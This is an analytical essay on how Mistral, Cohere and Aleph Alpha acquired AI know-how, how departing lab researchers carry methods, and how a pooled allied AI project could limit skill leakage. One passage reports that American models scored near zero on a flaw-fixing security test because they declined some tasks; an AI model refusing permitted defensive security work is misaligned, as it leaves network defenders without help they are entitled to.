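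According to the *Timeline of Mistral AI*, Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, two months after its founding and before it had a model to show. At the end of September it released Mistral 7B, which has seven billion parameters. In its paper on the model, Mistral reported that Mistral 7B beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every test in the comparison, and beat an older 34-billion-parameter Meta model at reasoning, mathematics and writing code.

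Five months was very fast for a new company, but Mistral 7B had only about one twenty-fifth as many parameters as BLOOM or Falcon-180B and needed far less compute. Mistral also ran the tests itself and compared the model mainly with a middle-sized Llama 2 rather than the largest one. It made a small model unusually efficient, at a size where a start-up could afford to compete.

### What Mistral's founders brought with them

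Any competitor could have used the founders' published work. Mistral 7B followed Llama's design with a few changes, and the DeepMind paper was open to everyone. But Mistral did not publish what text it had trained the model on, or how much, and experience at Meta would have helped most with these decisions. A paper usually lists the sources a team settled on and leaves out most of the mixtures it tried and rejected. Someone who remembers those failures can help a new team avoid them, as Lawrence's students did for other cyclotron builders. Without these details, outsiders cannot check how much of Mistral's method came from Meta.

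The founders also brought a reputation, which mattered less for Khan or Penney because governments paid for their work. Investors had no product to judge in June 2023, so they probably judged the three founders by what they had already built. Their reputation must also have helped with hiring, and Mistral's early staff included two, probably three, veterans of BigScience.

At least two of the founders, Lample and Lacroix, gained their experience of large models in Paris at an American company's expense and used it in the same city, so they did not have to bring it from abroad. By contrast, Urenco's members had to help pay for each other's plants to give their engineers comparable experience at home.

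France would probably have had its own developer without these three, since LightOn was building language models in Paris before Mistral existed. It is less likely that a new French company would have beaten a Meta model nearly twice the size of its own within five months.

### Mistral's position in 2026

According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, the French armed forces ministry signed an accord with Mistral in January 2026, which the ministry's AI agency, Amiad, manages. The accord favours Mistral as a French supplier, which fits the definition of a national champion, but it came almost three years after the company was founded, so it cannot explain Mistral's fast start. Mistral released a preview of its new flagship, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October. Journal du Net expected Amiad to like its ability to analyse satellite images.

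Lample told Journal du Net that some customers could get little or no access to closed models when they needed them to defend their networks, and that Mistral could give them a model they would own. Mistral planned to publish the weights three weeks after the preview. Pierre Stock, another executive, argued that cutting off access would then be much harder because copies would be all over the internet. Washington's suspension of Fable 5 in June had given customers a reason to worry about losing access.

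Publishing its best model was a fairly new policy for Mistral. Contrary Research's *Mistral AI* reports that in September 2025 most of the company's open models were its smaller ones, and customers had to pay for commercial use of the others. France gets no exclusive benefit from Large 4, since people in any country can now download it. The licence forbids them to sell access without a commercial agreement, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026). They also cannot learn from the weights how to train the next model, just as France cannot learn to make centrifuges by running the ones it gets from ETC.

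Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave the preview of Mistral's Large 4 38 points on version 4.3.2 of its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The firm ranked it as the best model outside the United States and China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. At least five Chinese models with open weights scored higher. The figures below are from Tom's Hardware. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

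| Model | Developer | Score | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | 46 | 1.0 trillion | 42 billion |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 45 | 753 billion | 40 billion |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 44 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai, China | 42 | 320 billion | 18 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 39 | 552 billion | 16 billion |
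| Mistral Large 4 Preview | Mistral, France | 38 | 1.05 trillion | 49–52 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 36 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |

The best American model was much further ahead. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By early December the testing firm had moved to version 5.0.2, on which the finished Large 4 scored 26 and the preview 25, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. The preview's score fell 13 points only because the tests had changed, so scores from different versions cannot be compared. Large 4 trailed the leader by 27 points if Fable 5.2's score is from the older version, and by 39 if it is from the newer one.

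### From Google Brain to Toronto

Gomez was an intern at Google when he co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). This 2017 paper introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models since. Gomez had worked at Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories. Observer's *Aidan Gomez’s Cohere Acquires Germany’s Aleph Alpha in Sovereign A.I. Push* (2026) reports that he had studied under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and that Frosst was also a former Google researcher.

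The transformer paper had been public for two years when Cohere's founders started the company, so its central idea gave them no lead over anyone else who had read it. But they had worked with transformers inside Google almost from the start. It is harder to judge how much this experience helped them than it is with Mistral, because Cohere built secure tools for businesses and governments rather than competing with Google for consumers.

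Some of what they knew had originally come from Canada. *Canada's AI Playbook* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes how researchers in Toronto and Montreal, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made several of the advances that led to large language models. American companies then did most of the commercial work by buying Canadian research ventures and hiring people who had trained in Canada. Cohere reversed this movement on a small scale. Its founders resemble the returning scientists in Carrigan's study of nuclear programmes, except that no government had sent them to Google or called them back.

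### Canada becomes a shareholder

Canada began by helping Cohere to get computing power. In December 2024 it offered the company up to C$240 million, the first investment from a new C$2 billion programme (Department of Finance Canada, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere*, 2024). When the government completed the deal in March 2025, it said the money was for a C$725 million project connected with a new data centre in Canada (Government of Canada, 2025). That August the government signed a memorandum with Cohere on using AI in its own services (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). The industry minister, Mélanie Joly, also promised in 2025 to make Cohere "a Canadian champion" (BetaKit, *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake*).

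On 29 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that the government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. BetaKit thought this was probably the largest stake a Canadian government had ever agreed to take in a technology company. The money is part of a planned C$7 billion funding round that would value Cohere at nearly C$36 billion, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. At that price, Canada would own about 4.5 percent. The other investors include the American chip company Nvidia and a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco.

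Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said that the investment gave Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology". A stake of less than 5 percent would not normally give the government much control, so its influence depends more on the conditions of the investment. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* reports that the government will pay in stages and that Cohere must give regular updates on its commitments. The company has promised to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada, spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing infrastructure by 2030 and stay headquartered and incorporated in the country. These commitments would not stop a Cohere researcher from leaving for an American laboratory, because they bind only the company.

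Gomez said at the announcement that Cohere was the largest AI company outside the United States and China. But Artificial Analysis had ranked Mistral Large 4 as the best model from outside those countries three weeks earlier.

### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known developer of language models, in Heidelberg in 2019, the same year as Cohere. In late 2023 it announced a funding round of more than $500 million, but The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* notes that part of this consisted of research, business and licensing commitments. Unlike Mistral and Cohere, the company stopped trying to build ever-larger language models in September 2024 and turned to a platform that customers could also use with other developers' models. Andrulis argued that building a purely European model no longer made business sense. He had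 to step down as chief executive in October 2025.

In April 2026, Cohere agreed to take over the German company Aleph Alpha. Aleph Alpha's shareholders would get one Cohere share for every nine they held, and the combined company would have headquarters in Canada and Germany. Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl and more than a fifth of Aleph Alpha, committed $600 million in financing, according to the companies' announcement, *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). Schwarz's cloud business will host Cohere's systems. At the end of October, the merger was in its final stages.

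A source told The Decoder that Aleph Alpha's contracts with the German digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg were a major attraction for Cohere. The German government also plans to become a main customer of the combined company and to favour AI of this kind in public purchasing. Cohere would therefore gain German public-sector customers as well as more engineers.

Observer describes the merger as a pooling of talent and compute, and both governments support it. But the merger does not make Cohere a pooled project, because shareholders own the company and no treaty gives the two states joint control. If Germany later wanted its own developer again, it could try to hire German engineers who had trained at Cohere. This would closely resemble member leakage, but no agreement between governments would permit or forbid it.

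### Why the gap has lasted

Their employers' computing power was the most obvious thing Mistral's founders could not take with them. Mistral trained Large 3, its previous flagship, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), and IO+ reports that it used 3,800 of the newer Grace Blackwell chips for Large 4. Abu Dhabi had already trained Falcon-180B on slightly more chips, although each Grace Blackwell chip can do far more work. Journal du Net called the Large 4 cluster extremely small.

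Governments have not been able to close this gap. The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts Canada's C$2 billion for AI computing with the C$13 billion that Meta is spending on a single data centre in Alberta. Cohere's entire planned funding round, which must also pay for staff and products, is little more than half the cost of that data centre. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, said that a handful of companies had more computing power than any government, including that of the United States. Europe has offered to open its public supercomputers to Canadian researchers and start-ups, The Standard reports, but the Canadians would have to share them with many other users.

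Mistral also depends on Nvidia for its chips, a form of black-box supply. Nothing its founders learned at Meta or DeepMind would help them replace those chips if the US government restricted their sale.

The Chinese models complicate this explanation. GLM-5.3-Flash has about a third as many parameters as Large 4, both in total and per token, yet scored four points more. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro is about the same size as Large 4 and scored eight points more. It cost $0.13 per test task, against a list price of $1.13 for Mistral's preview. A model's size does not show how much compute went into training it, since a developer can train a small model for a very long time. The Chinese companies may simply have used more chips, but they may also have had better data or training methods, in which case Mistral was short of know-how as well as compute.

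Know-how also goes out of date. Mensch, Lample and Lacroix left their laboratories by early 2023, so what they knew then about training a model like LLaMA could not have included methods that others developed later. Their company has evidently kept learning, since Large 4 scored 26 on the newer version of the index and Mistral Medium 3.5, from earlier in 2026, scored only 5. But Large 4 is probably a much bigger model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from new skill.

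A third possibility is that the two companies had a different goal. Cohere chose business customers from the beginning. Mistral AI's posts from the spring of 2026 are largely about tools for companies, such as connections to business data and automated workflows. In Mistral's early results, Large 4 scored three times as high as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of legal work, and it also did well in finance. A general index can undervalue a model designed for particular customers.

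However, the index's newer version also tests how well models automate office tasks and reason about professional documents, so a focus on business should not have held Large 4 back in those parts. Mistral's best-known success came on a test of finding and fixing security flaws, where Large 4 scored 82 percent, GPT-6 Astra scored 0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1. That result is less impressive than it looks, because the American models had declined some of the tasks, and both beat Large 4 on the two other security tests that Tom's Hardware lists. A model that does the work may still be the better choice for a customer defending a network, but this advantage comes more from Mistral's usage rules than from its skill in training models.

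A lack of capital can lead a company to focus on its product. Aleph Alpha turned to its platform because it no longer wanted to pay for the race to build larger models, and a company that cannot lead on capability has good reason to offer customers control over their data instead. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate, though less so for Cohere, which chose its focus in 2019.

Compute and capital are therefore the most likely main causes of the gap with the American leaders, but they explain the gap with the Chinese companies less well. New data centres might help to test this explanation. Mistral has committed about $1.4 billion to sites in Sweden and wants a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. Cohere must spend its C$1.7 billion by the same year. If their models caught up as their share of the world's compute grew, that would suggest a shortage of chips was the main obstacle.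 But their share may not grow, since Meta's site in Alberta alone will cost more than seven times what Cohere has promised to spend.

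## What departing AI researchers can still take with them

Mistral's founders used what they had learned at Google and Meta to start a French company. In June 2026 Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued that a group of allied countries could deliberately gain know-how in the same way. He called hiring former laboratory staff a largely legal form of industrial espionage, and warned that the opportunity might soon disappear. The evidence supports his claim that countries can gain know-how this way, although few of the teams that left have built a strong model. It is harder to check whether the opportunity is disappearing, but the best reason to think so is that AI systems now do much of the work researchers used to learn from.

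### Who moves, and for how much

Leicht thinks the American laboratories stay level with one another partly because leading researchers change employers and take their methods with them, so no secret lasts long. An allied project that hired enough of these people would start with many unpublished techniques.

AI researchers do move between rival companies. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* describes eight engineers and executives who allegedly left Elon Musk's company xAI for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025. A year later Anthropic and OpenAI each hired a prominent Google researcher, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026). An article reposted by Low (2026) reports that the heads of the largest technology companies were offering more than $300 million to hire AI experts. But the size of an offer does not show whether the employer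 wants a rival's methods, the person's judgement about which experiments to run, or simply to keep that person away from a competitor.

New companies lose people in the same way. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in early 2025, lost one co-founder to Meta that October and two more to OpenAI in January 2026. Governments that hired researchers for a joint project would have to keep outbidding the laboratories they had hired from.

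### What the leavers have built

Thinking Machines is the best test of Leicht's first claim, because it set out to build a large general model like those its founders had worked on at OpenAI. It released its first large model, Inkling, in July 2026, about a year and a half after its founding. The company says in *Inkling* (2026) that it trained the model from scratch and published the full weights. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*, Inkling scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points above the previous best American open model but below the best Chinese ones. The company itself said that Inkling was not the strongest model available.

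Its next model, Inkling 2 Small, followed in November. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave it 31 points on a newer version of the index, 18 more than its predecessor, Inkling Small. The model would be the best open model from outside China once the company released the weights. It scored 25 percent on one coding test, where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a medium setting scored 11 percent, but 13 percent on another, where Sonnet scored 30 percent. It also produced about five times as much text per task as Sonnet.

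An experienced team with $2 billion went from nothing to roughly the level of good open models in a year and a half. That is quick, but the result is well short of the frontier. Mistral took only five months in 2023, though its model had less than a hundredth as many parameters as Inkling.

Yann LeCun's company, AMI, has brought more experienced people to Europe but has shown less so far. LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025 and based AMI in Paris, with several other former Meta employees. It started with about a dozen employees and $1.03 billion, which The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* called the largest seed round ever in Europe. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that AMI had no product or research result in its own name at the time. In September 2026 one of its founders said it was still researching and building,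 according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*.

The following month, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study claiming that a small model trained on good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*). This is a research claim, and no competitive AMI system is available yet.

AMI is a poor test of whether hiring can transfer frontier methods, because LeCun does not want to repeat what the language-model laboratories do. He is developing world models, which learn to predict how physical surroundings will change. He started from JEPA, an architecture he had already published while at Meta, so rivals could read about it too. Leicht thinks such laboratories are unlikely to succeed, and suspects that if a better approach existed, a developer with far more computing power would find it first.

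Several people who left Google DeepMind have stayed in London. *Essa startup nasceu há um mês* (Exame, 2026) counts three new companies that came out of its London offices in 2026. David Silver, known for the Go-playing program AlphaGo, raised about $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. A group from DeepMind and OpenAI raised more than $600 million for Recursive Superintelligence. A month after it was incorporated, Emulate was negotiating to raise up to $700 million. *Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Thore Graepel, another of AlphaGo's creators, also launched a London laboratory in October.

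These companies are too young to judge by their models, but their choice of subject is informative. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver wants to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Emulate's founders come from DeepMind's work on world models, a field that Exame describes as less contested than language models. People who have just left a rich laboratory may avoid competing with it directly because they know what that costs. If so, much of what they know about training the largest language models goes unused.

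The wider record of AI neolabs is modest. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 founded in two years, with $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 percent had released anything commercial, though the rest are not all failures, since some never meant to release a product quickly. But Ashu Garg, a venture investor quoted in the article that Low reposted, expected the vast majority to produce something only slightly better than what already exists.

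### What the law forbids

American courts have done little to stop this movement. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken its confidential information to their new jobs, including source code for the chatbot Grok. Two of the eight former employees, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, allegedly copied material around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again, then dismissed it for good in June. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate xAI's secrets, or that Li disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

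Mondaq explains why a trade secret case over a departing employee is difficult to win in California. In many other places, a company can argue that a former employee who takes a similar job will inevitably use its secrets there. A California court rejected this argument in 2002 because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete agreement, which state policy does not allow. A company there has to show that its rival acquired, disclosed or used a secret, not just that the rival's new engineer knows one.

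The ruling protects the hiring company more than the person it hires. A month before suing OpenAI, xAI had sued one of its own former employees, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. Copying files is a serious risk for a departing researcher, but remembering that a certain mixture of training text failed is much safer. California law is therefore most lenient towards remembered know-how, which mattered most in the nuclear cases.

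Employers elsewhere have more power over departing staff. English courts can enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. A company can also keep a departing employee on the payroll but away from work during a notice period. AI changes so fast that even six months away would make part of what someone knows out of date.

Such limits have not prevented the London companies from starting. Emulate's founders helped develop Genie, which DeepMind launched in January 2026, and they had incorporated their own company by August. That does not prove they were free to begin work at once, and DeepMind may have chosen not to enforce its contracts. In the United States, Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, and three colleagues announced their company, Discovery Loop, the day he left. Google's parent company, Alphabet, later invested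 in it, so Alphabet evidently had no strong objection.

A government could restrict former employees more than their employers can. If Washington put training methods under export control, an American who joined an allied project might break the deemed-export rule by explaining those methods to foreign colleagues. This would obstruct Leicht's plan more than any trade-secret suit has so far.

### Secrecy inside the laboratories

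Leicht says that laboratories increasingly separate their teams, so each researcher knows less about the overall work. He gives no evidence for this, but it would be a natural change from how some laboratories used to work. In 2024 the firm Gladstone AI found minimal security at AI laboratories and heard of people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision, according to The Washington Times (2024). If xAI's allegations are true, two of its engineers were still able to copy source code in 2025.

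Separating teams also worked only partly in the Manhattan Project, where scientists talked across Groves's compartments to get their work done. AI researchers may have less need to talk across teams. Leicht expects a laboratory's own AI systems to take over some of the information sharing between teams, so strict separation would hinder the employer's work less.

Hiring a whole group is one way around this. If each person knows one part of a method, several people from neighbouring teams can reconstruct most of it. The new companies already recruit this way. Three of Emulate's founders worked on Genie together, and Discovery Loop's four founders have worked together for 14 to 30 years. In September 2026 Silver took on six "cofounders", including several DeepMind veterans. Separation therefore probably makes group hiring more expensive before it makes such hiring useless. A government project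 might struggle to attract a complete team, but it could afford one more easily than most start-ups.

### When AI agents do the work

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are a more serious obstacle. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the figure, and code is only one part of research. People may still choose the experiments, reject bad results and decide what to build next. Leicht similarly describes human staff as coming up with ideas and attending meetings while agents write and run the code.

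Delegating programming to AI agents changes what engineers know when they leave a laboratory. An engineer who wrote a training program and spent months repairing it can usually build another one. If the engineer only told an agent what the program should do, they may know why it was needed and how to tell whether it works, but remember few of the details. They keep this judgement, which may be the more valuable part, but the skill of doing the work quickly stays with the laboratory's agent.

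Agents may also leave a written record of what they tried and what failed, which researchers often kept only in their heads. This would make tacit knowledge explicit and easier to steal. But a law-abiding researcher could take less of it away, because trade-secret suits centre on files.

A new employer can rent agents, as long as someone will supply them. Leicht reports that Anthropic has already limited the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, and that others may do the same. He expects a new project to work much more slowly until it has built its own coding agents. Renting agents is a form of black-box supply, and the suspension of Fable 5 in June showed how suddenly a supplier can end it.

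Discovery Loop suggests that the right people can rebuild some of this quickly. By early December, four months after its launch, it had 43 employees and had run more than 5,000 automatic "improvement cycles", in which agents work on its models and infrastructure. Its staff had also built their own systems for storing code, managing files and scheduling jobs on its servers. All this comes from Dean's own account, and the number of cycles does not show how many improved anything. The company has no product yet, and Dean has not published the data behind his claim that his staff were at least ten times as productive as people in other organisations he knew.

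Few teams have founders like these, so Discovery Loop shows what is possible more than what is typical. Even so, it weakens the idea that people who leave a laboratory are helpless without its agents, since the best of them know how to build new ones. They may not be able to recover the lead that a laboratory gains if its own agents are much better than those it sells.

### Know-how without chips

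Researchers also leave their employer's computing power behind. The Falcon team learned how to find faulty chips in a cluster of thousands, knowledge that is of little use without a cluster. The computing power needed to train a model has also grown. As a rule of thumb, the computation required is proportional to the model's active parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. On that basis, Inkling, with 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens, took about three times as much computation as Falcon-180B. This estimate excludes failed experiments and the later stages of training.

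Leicht's rough budget for an allied project allows about $65 billion for staff over four years and $275–300 billion for chips and the data centres to house them. He admits that the second figure could be far off. But even if the true cost were half that, computing power would still cost more than twice as much as the staff, who would be among the best-paid people in the world.

Former employees usually rent computing power, often from the companies they have left. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence runs on Google's cloud service with Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*), so a British company founded by people from DeepMind depends on DeepMind's American owner for its equipment. Renting is expensive at the largest scale. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for one cluster. At that price, AMI's seed round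 would have paid for less than four weeks.

The same deal shows that chips are not enough either. xAI had built one of the world's largest clusters, but it fell behind and now rents computing power to a competitor that can make better use of it. Meta also has enormous resources and has paid heavily for researchers, yet Leicht describes its laboratory as still struggling. Know-how and chips are each worth much more when a company has both, so it is hard to say how much of a company's success comes from the people it hired.

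Allies cannot simply persuade an entire American company to move. Leicht argued in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that Anthropic needs American investors and its existing access to computing power too much to leave. Individual researchers are freer to go, but an allied government that recruits them has to provide the money and chips that the company would have lost by moving.

### What published models already provide

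A country can get close to the frontier without hiring any former laboratory staff, by downloading an open model. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The value of hiring should therefore be measured against what the country could do with an open model, just as Britain's gain from Los Alamos should be measured against the bomb it would have built anyway.

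By this standard, hiring has so far added little to the capability of the models a country can use. In October, Mistral Large 4 scored lower than at least five Chinese models that anyone could download. Inkling 2 Small beat one of those five, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but it came from an American company.

The new companies also use open models. Thinking Machines generated some of Inkling's training data with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, even though it had people who knew OpenAI's methods. The coding company Cursor built its own model on Kimi K2.5. Experienced staff and open models complement each other, because someone who has trained a large model knows better how to use another company's.

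Experienced people matter more if a country wants to make the next model, because it cannot learn how to do so from published weights alone. A country that relies on published weights also needs the developers, who are mostly Chinese at present, to keep publishing. If those developers stopped publishing, former laboratory staff would give the country some protection.

The four-month estimate may also make the frontier look closer than it is. Outsiders can compare only the models they can test, and a laboratory may be using a better one internally. Some followers improve their models by training them on the answers of stronger ones. Leicht says they could no longer do this if laboratories kept their best models to themselves. Open models would then fall further behind, and former employees would become more valuable because they would be one of the few remaining sources of information about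 the frontier.

American companies have a commercial reason to let that happen. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast on global problems, Leicht said that if a follower stayed four months behind, they would have only four months to sell each exclusive model before a free one undercut it. Their government would have the same four months to prepare for terrorists and hostile states gaining the same capabilities. Both would have grounds to hide more of their work from outsiders and from many of their own staff.

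## How to design a pooled AI project with leakage in mind

Allied governments that recruit experienced researchers for a joint project will also be training people who may later leave it. Five proposals from 2024 to 2026 describe how such a project could work, but they differ on how far its skills should spread. Several contain careful plans against spying but little about members that leave with what they have learned.

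### What the proposals do with know-how

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. Using his own judgement, he ranked it against a purely national project and a private one on seven qualities. The allied project came first on five, including safety and legitimacy, and last on feasibility. It came second to the national project on security, because a single government can impose strict vetting, physical protection and cybersecurity.

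Belfield is mainly concerned with security against outsider leakage. He wants to stop adversaries from stealing the models or the insights behind them. He cites Klaus Fuchs as a reason to worry about admitting allies, though he points out that several of the atomic spies were American. He pays much less attention to member leakage. He mentions that the United States denied Britain the bomb after the war, but not that Britain then built its own with people who had worked at Los Alamos. He treats an ally's freedom to withdraw as a useful check on Washington, but does not discuss what the ally's engineers could then do with their training.

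*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution, costing €30–35 billion over its first three years, that would sort research by how dangerous the results could be. It would run most of its less sensitive programmes through universities and companies in many countries, with the aim of getting the results to start-ups and spin-offs. In-house teams would almost always handle work with possible military uses, with very little outside collaboration. Partners' access would depend on their security clearance and how far the institution trusted them.

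*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint project for countries that have talent, data and computing power but too little of each to keep up alone. Members would share the rights to what they developed, including industrial secrets as well as patents. The paper notes that frontier developers rely mainly on secrets, so this would entitle every member to the most useful know-how. It also counts stronger national AI industries as a benefit, even if the project never reaches the frontier. It gives no rule for staff who return home or for a member that leaves, so it is unclear whether a former member could keep using the shared secrets.

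*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan in which the spread of skills is most welcome. Each country would nominate a laboratory or company, such as Mistral, Cohere or Japan's RIKEN. These would share expertise, computing power and the expensive first stage of training, and each would then adapt the model for its own country and run it there. If a Spanish or Nordic company became good at adapting and running the model, the project would have achieved its aim. The company's skills would count as leakage only if it used them to train a rival model from scratch.

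Leicht worries about members leaving mainly because they would withdraw resources. He offers his $500 billion plan both as a serious proposal and as a demonstration of how unlikely it is to happen. It would combine teams from Mistral, Cohere and other firms into one company with about 3,000 technical staff. He expects the US government to tempt individual members away, perhaps with data centres and exemptions from export controls. He therefore wants members to commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure irrevocably and in advance. A treasury can commit money this way, but Leicht does not explain how members could commit people, who can resign.

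| Proposal | Where the staff would work | What members would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Mainly at secure sites in the United States | Use of the model online, or a licensed copy of its weights |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Partner institutions across Europe, and secure in-house teams | Open models, licensed weights or an online service, depending on the risk |
| Abecassis and colleagues | A few core facilities, fewer than the number of members | Probably licensed models, and shared research findings |
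| Tan and colleagues | National laboratories and companies | A shared base model, from which each makes its own |
| Leicht | One company spread over several cities | Use of the model, and shares in the company |

### What Canada and the European Union chose

Governments have so far preferred looser arrangements than any of these plans. Around the Canada–EU summit at the end of October 2026, Europe offered to open its public supercomputers to Canadian researchers and start-ups, and Canada announced its investment in Cohere. The two sides were pooling access to computing power but still backing their own companies.

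Sharing computers in this way spreads little know-how. A Canadian start-up that runs a job on a European machine learns to use the machine, but not how Mistral chooses its training text. The governments also do not have to agree on who owns the result. But each side pays separately for much of the same research. Abecassis and colleagues think that backing national champions fragments effort, is expensive, and still leaves countries behind the frontier.

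Canada's investment could also make a closer union harder. Leicht proposes absorbing Cohere with little regard for its present structure, which would be hard to reconcile with the company's promise to stay Canadian. Cohere could more easily join the project that Tan and colleagues propose, at least in a loose version that kept the companies separate.

### An illustrative calculation

Members of a pooled project have less reason to try a national programme, but the experience they gain helps them succeed if they do. The chance that a member builds a successful programme is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any study.

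| Situation of the country | Chance that it tries | Chance that it succeeds if it tries | Chance of a successful national programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside any pool | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Inside a pool | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| After the pool breaks up | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

A pool that lasts lowers the chance of a national programme from 6 to 5 percent. If it breaks up, the chance rises to 15 percent, because the members regain their motive to start one and keep their skills. A 10 percent chance of break-up is enough to cancel the benefit, since 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.06. Over ten years, that is only about 1 percent a year.

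The result depends heavily on how much people learn, and nobody can estimate that accurately enough to tell the following cases apart. If experience in the pool raised the chance of success to 40 percent instead of 50, the figures would be 4 percent inside the pool and 12 percent after a break-up, and the pool would benefit its members as long as the risk of break-up stayed below 25 percent. If it raised the chance to 60 percent, the pool would have no benefit even if it were certain to last.

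The calculation also treats the break-up as an accident. But a member that wants its own programme may cause the break-up, and its chance of trying to build one would then be much higher than 30 percent. Members would have learned little from a pool that failed in its first year, though, so their chance of success might still be close to 20 percent.

Whether a higher figure is bad depends on what the founders want. The calculation assumes they want to avoid rival national programmes, for example because they fear a race or do not want to pay for the same work twice. A government that mainly wanted a capable domestic industry might be content with 15 percent, although it would have lost the joint project.

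### Black-box access

A pooled project can limit member leakage by letting members use a model without teaching them how to make one. If this kept their chance of success at 20 percent, the chance of a national programme would be 2 percent inside the pool and 6 percent after a break-up, no worse than if the pool had never existed.

Black-box access works for members that send only money. It slows research little, because the project treats them as customers and doesn't need their staff. Members that send researchers will learn how to train a model, because their staff help to do it. The project could exclude those researchers from the most important work, but it would then lose much of the talent it was set up to combine, and research would slow a great deal.

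Both cases can badly damage trust. Iran and Turkey ran national programmes despite their shares in Eurodif and the F-35. If members that felt shut out were as likely to try a national programme as countries outside the pool, the 2 percent would rise to 6 and withholding the know-how would have achieved nothing. The risk seems greatest in Belfield's partnership, where the computers would be in the United States and Washington would make most of the decisions. He wrote in 2024, before the suspension of Fable 5 made allies afraid of losing access.

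Licensing the model's weights could reduce this fear. Belfield suggests sending them to approved companies or public agencies in each country, which he compares to an enrichment plant supplying fuel to power stations. A member could continue to run its copy if relations soured, but would not learn how to train the next model. But the project would then have to protect the weights in many places. Belfield also wants someone to monitor the licensees in case they copy the model or retrain it to do something dangerous.

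Petropoulos and colleagues would publish models at first, license the weights when publication became too risky, and run the most dangerous models only on the institution's own computers. This makes sense as a precaution against misuse. But members would lose the right to hold a copy just as the models became most valuable, so they might want a firm promise of continued service before agreeing.

### Divided work

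Members could also specialise, so that none learns the whole job. At Airbus, for example, Britain makes wings and Germany makes fuselages. Tan and colleagues expect a similar division to develop in AI, with some members concentrating on the first stage of training and others on testing or adapting the model. A country that had only tested models would have much to learn before it could train one.

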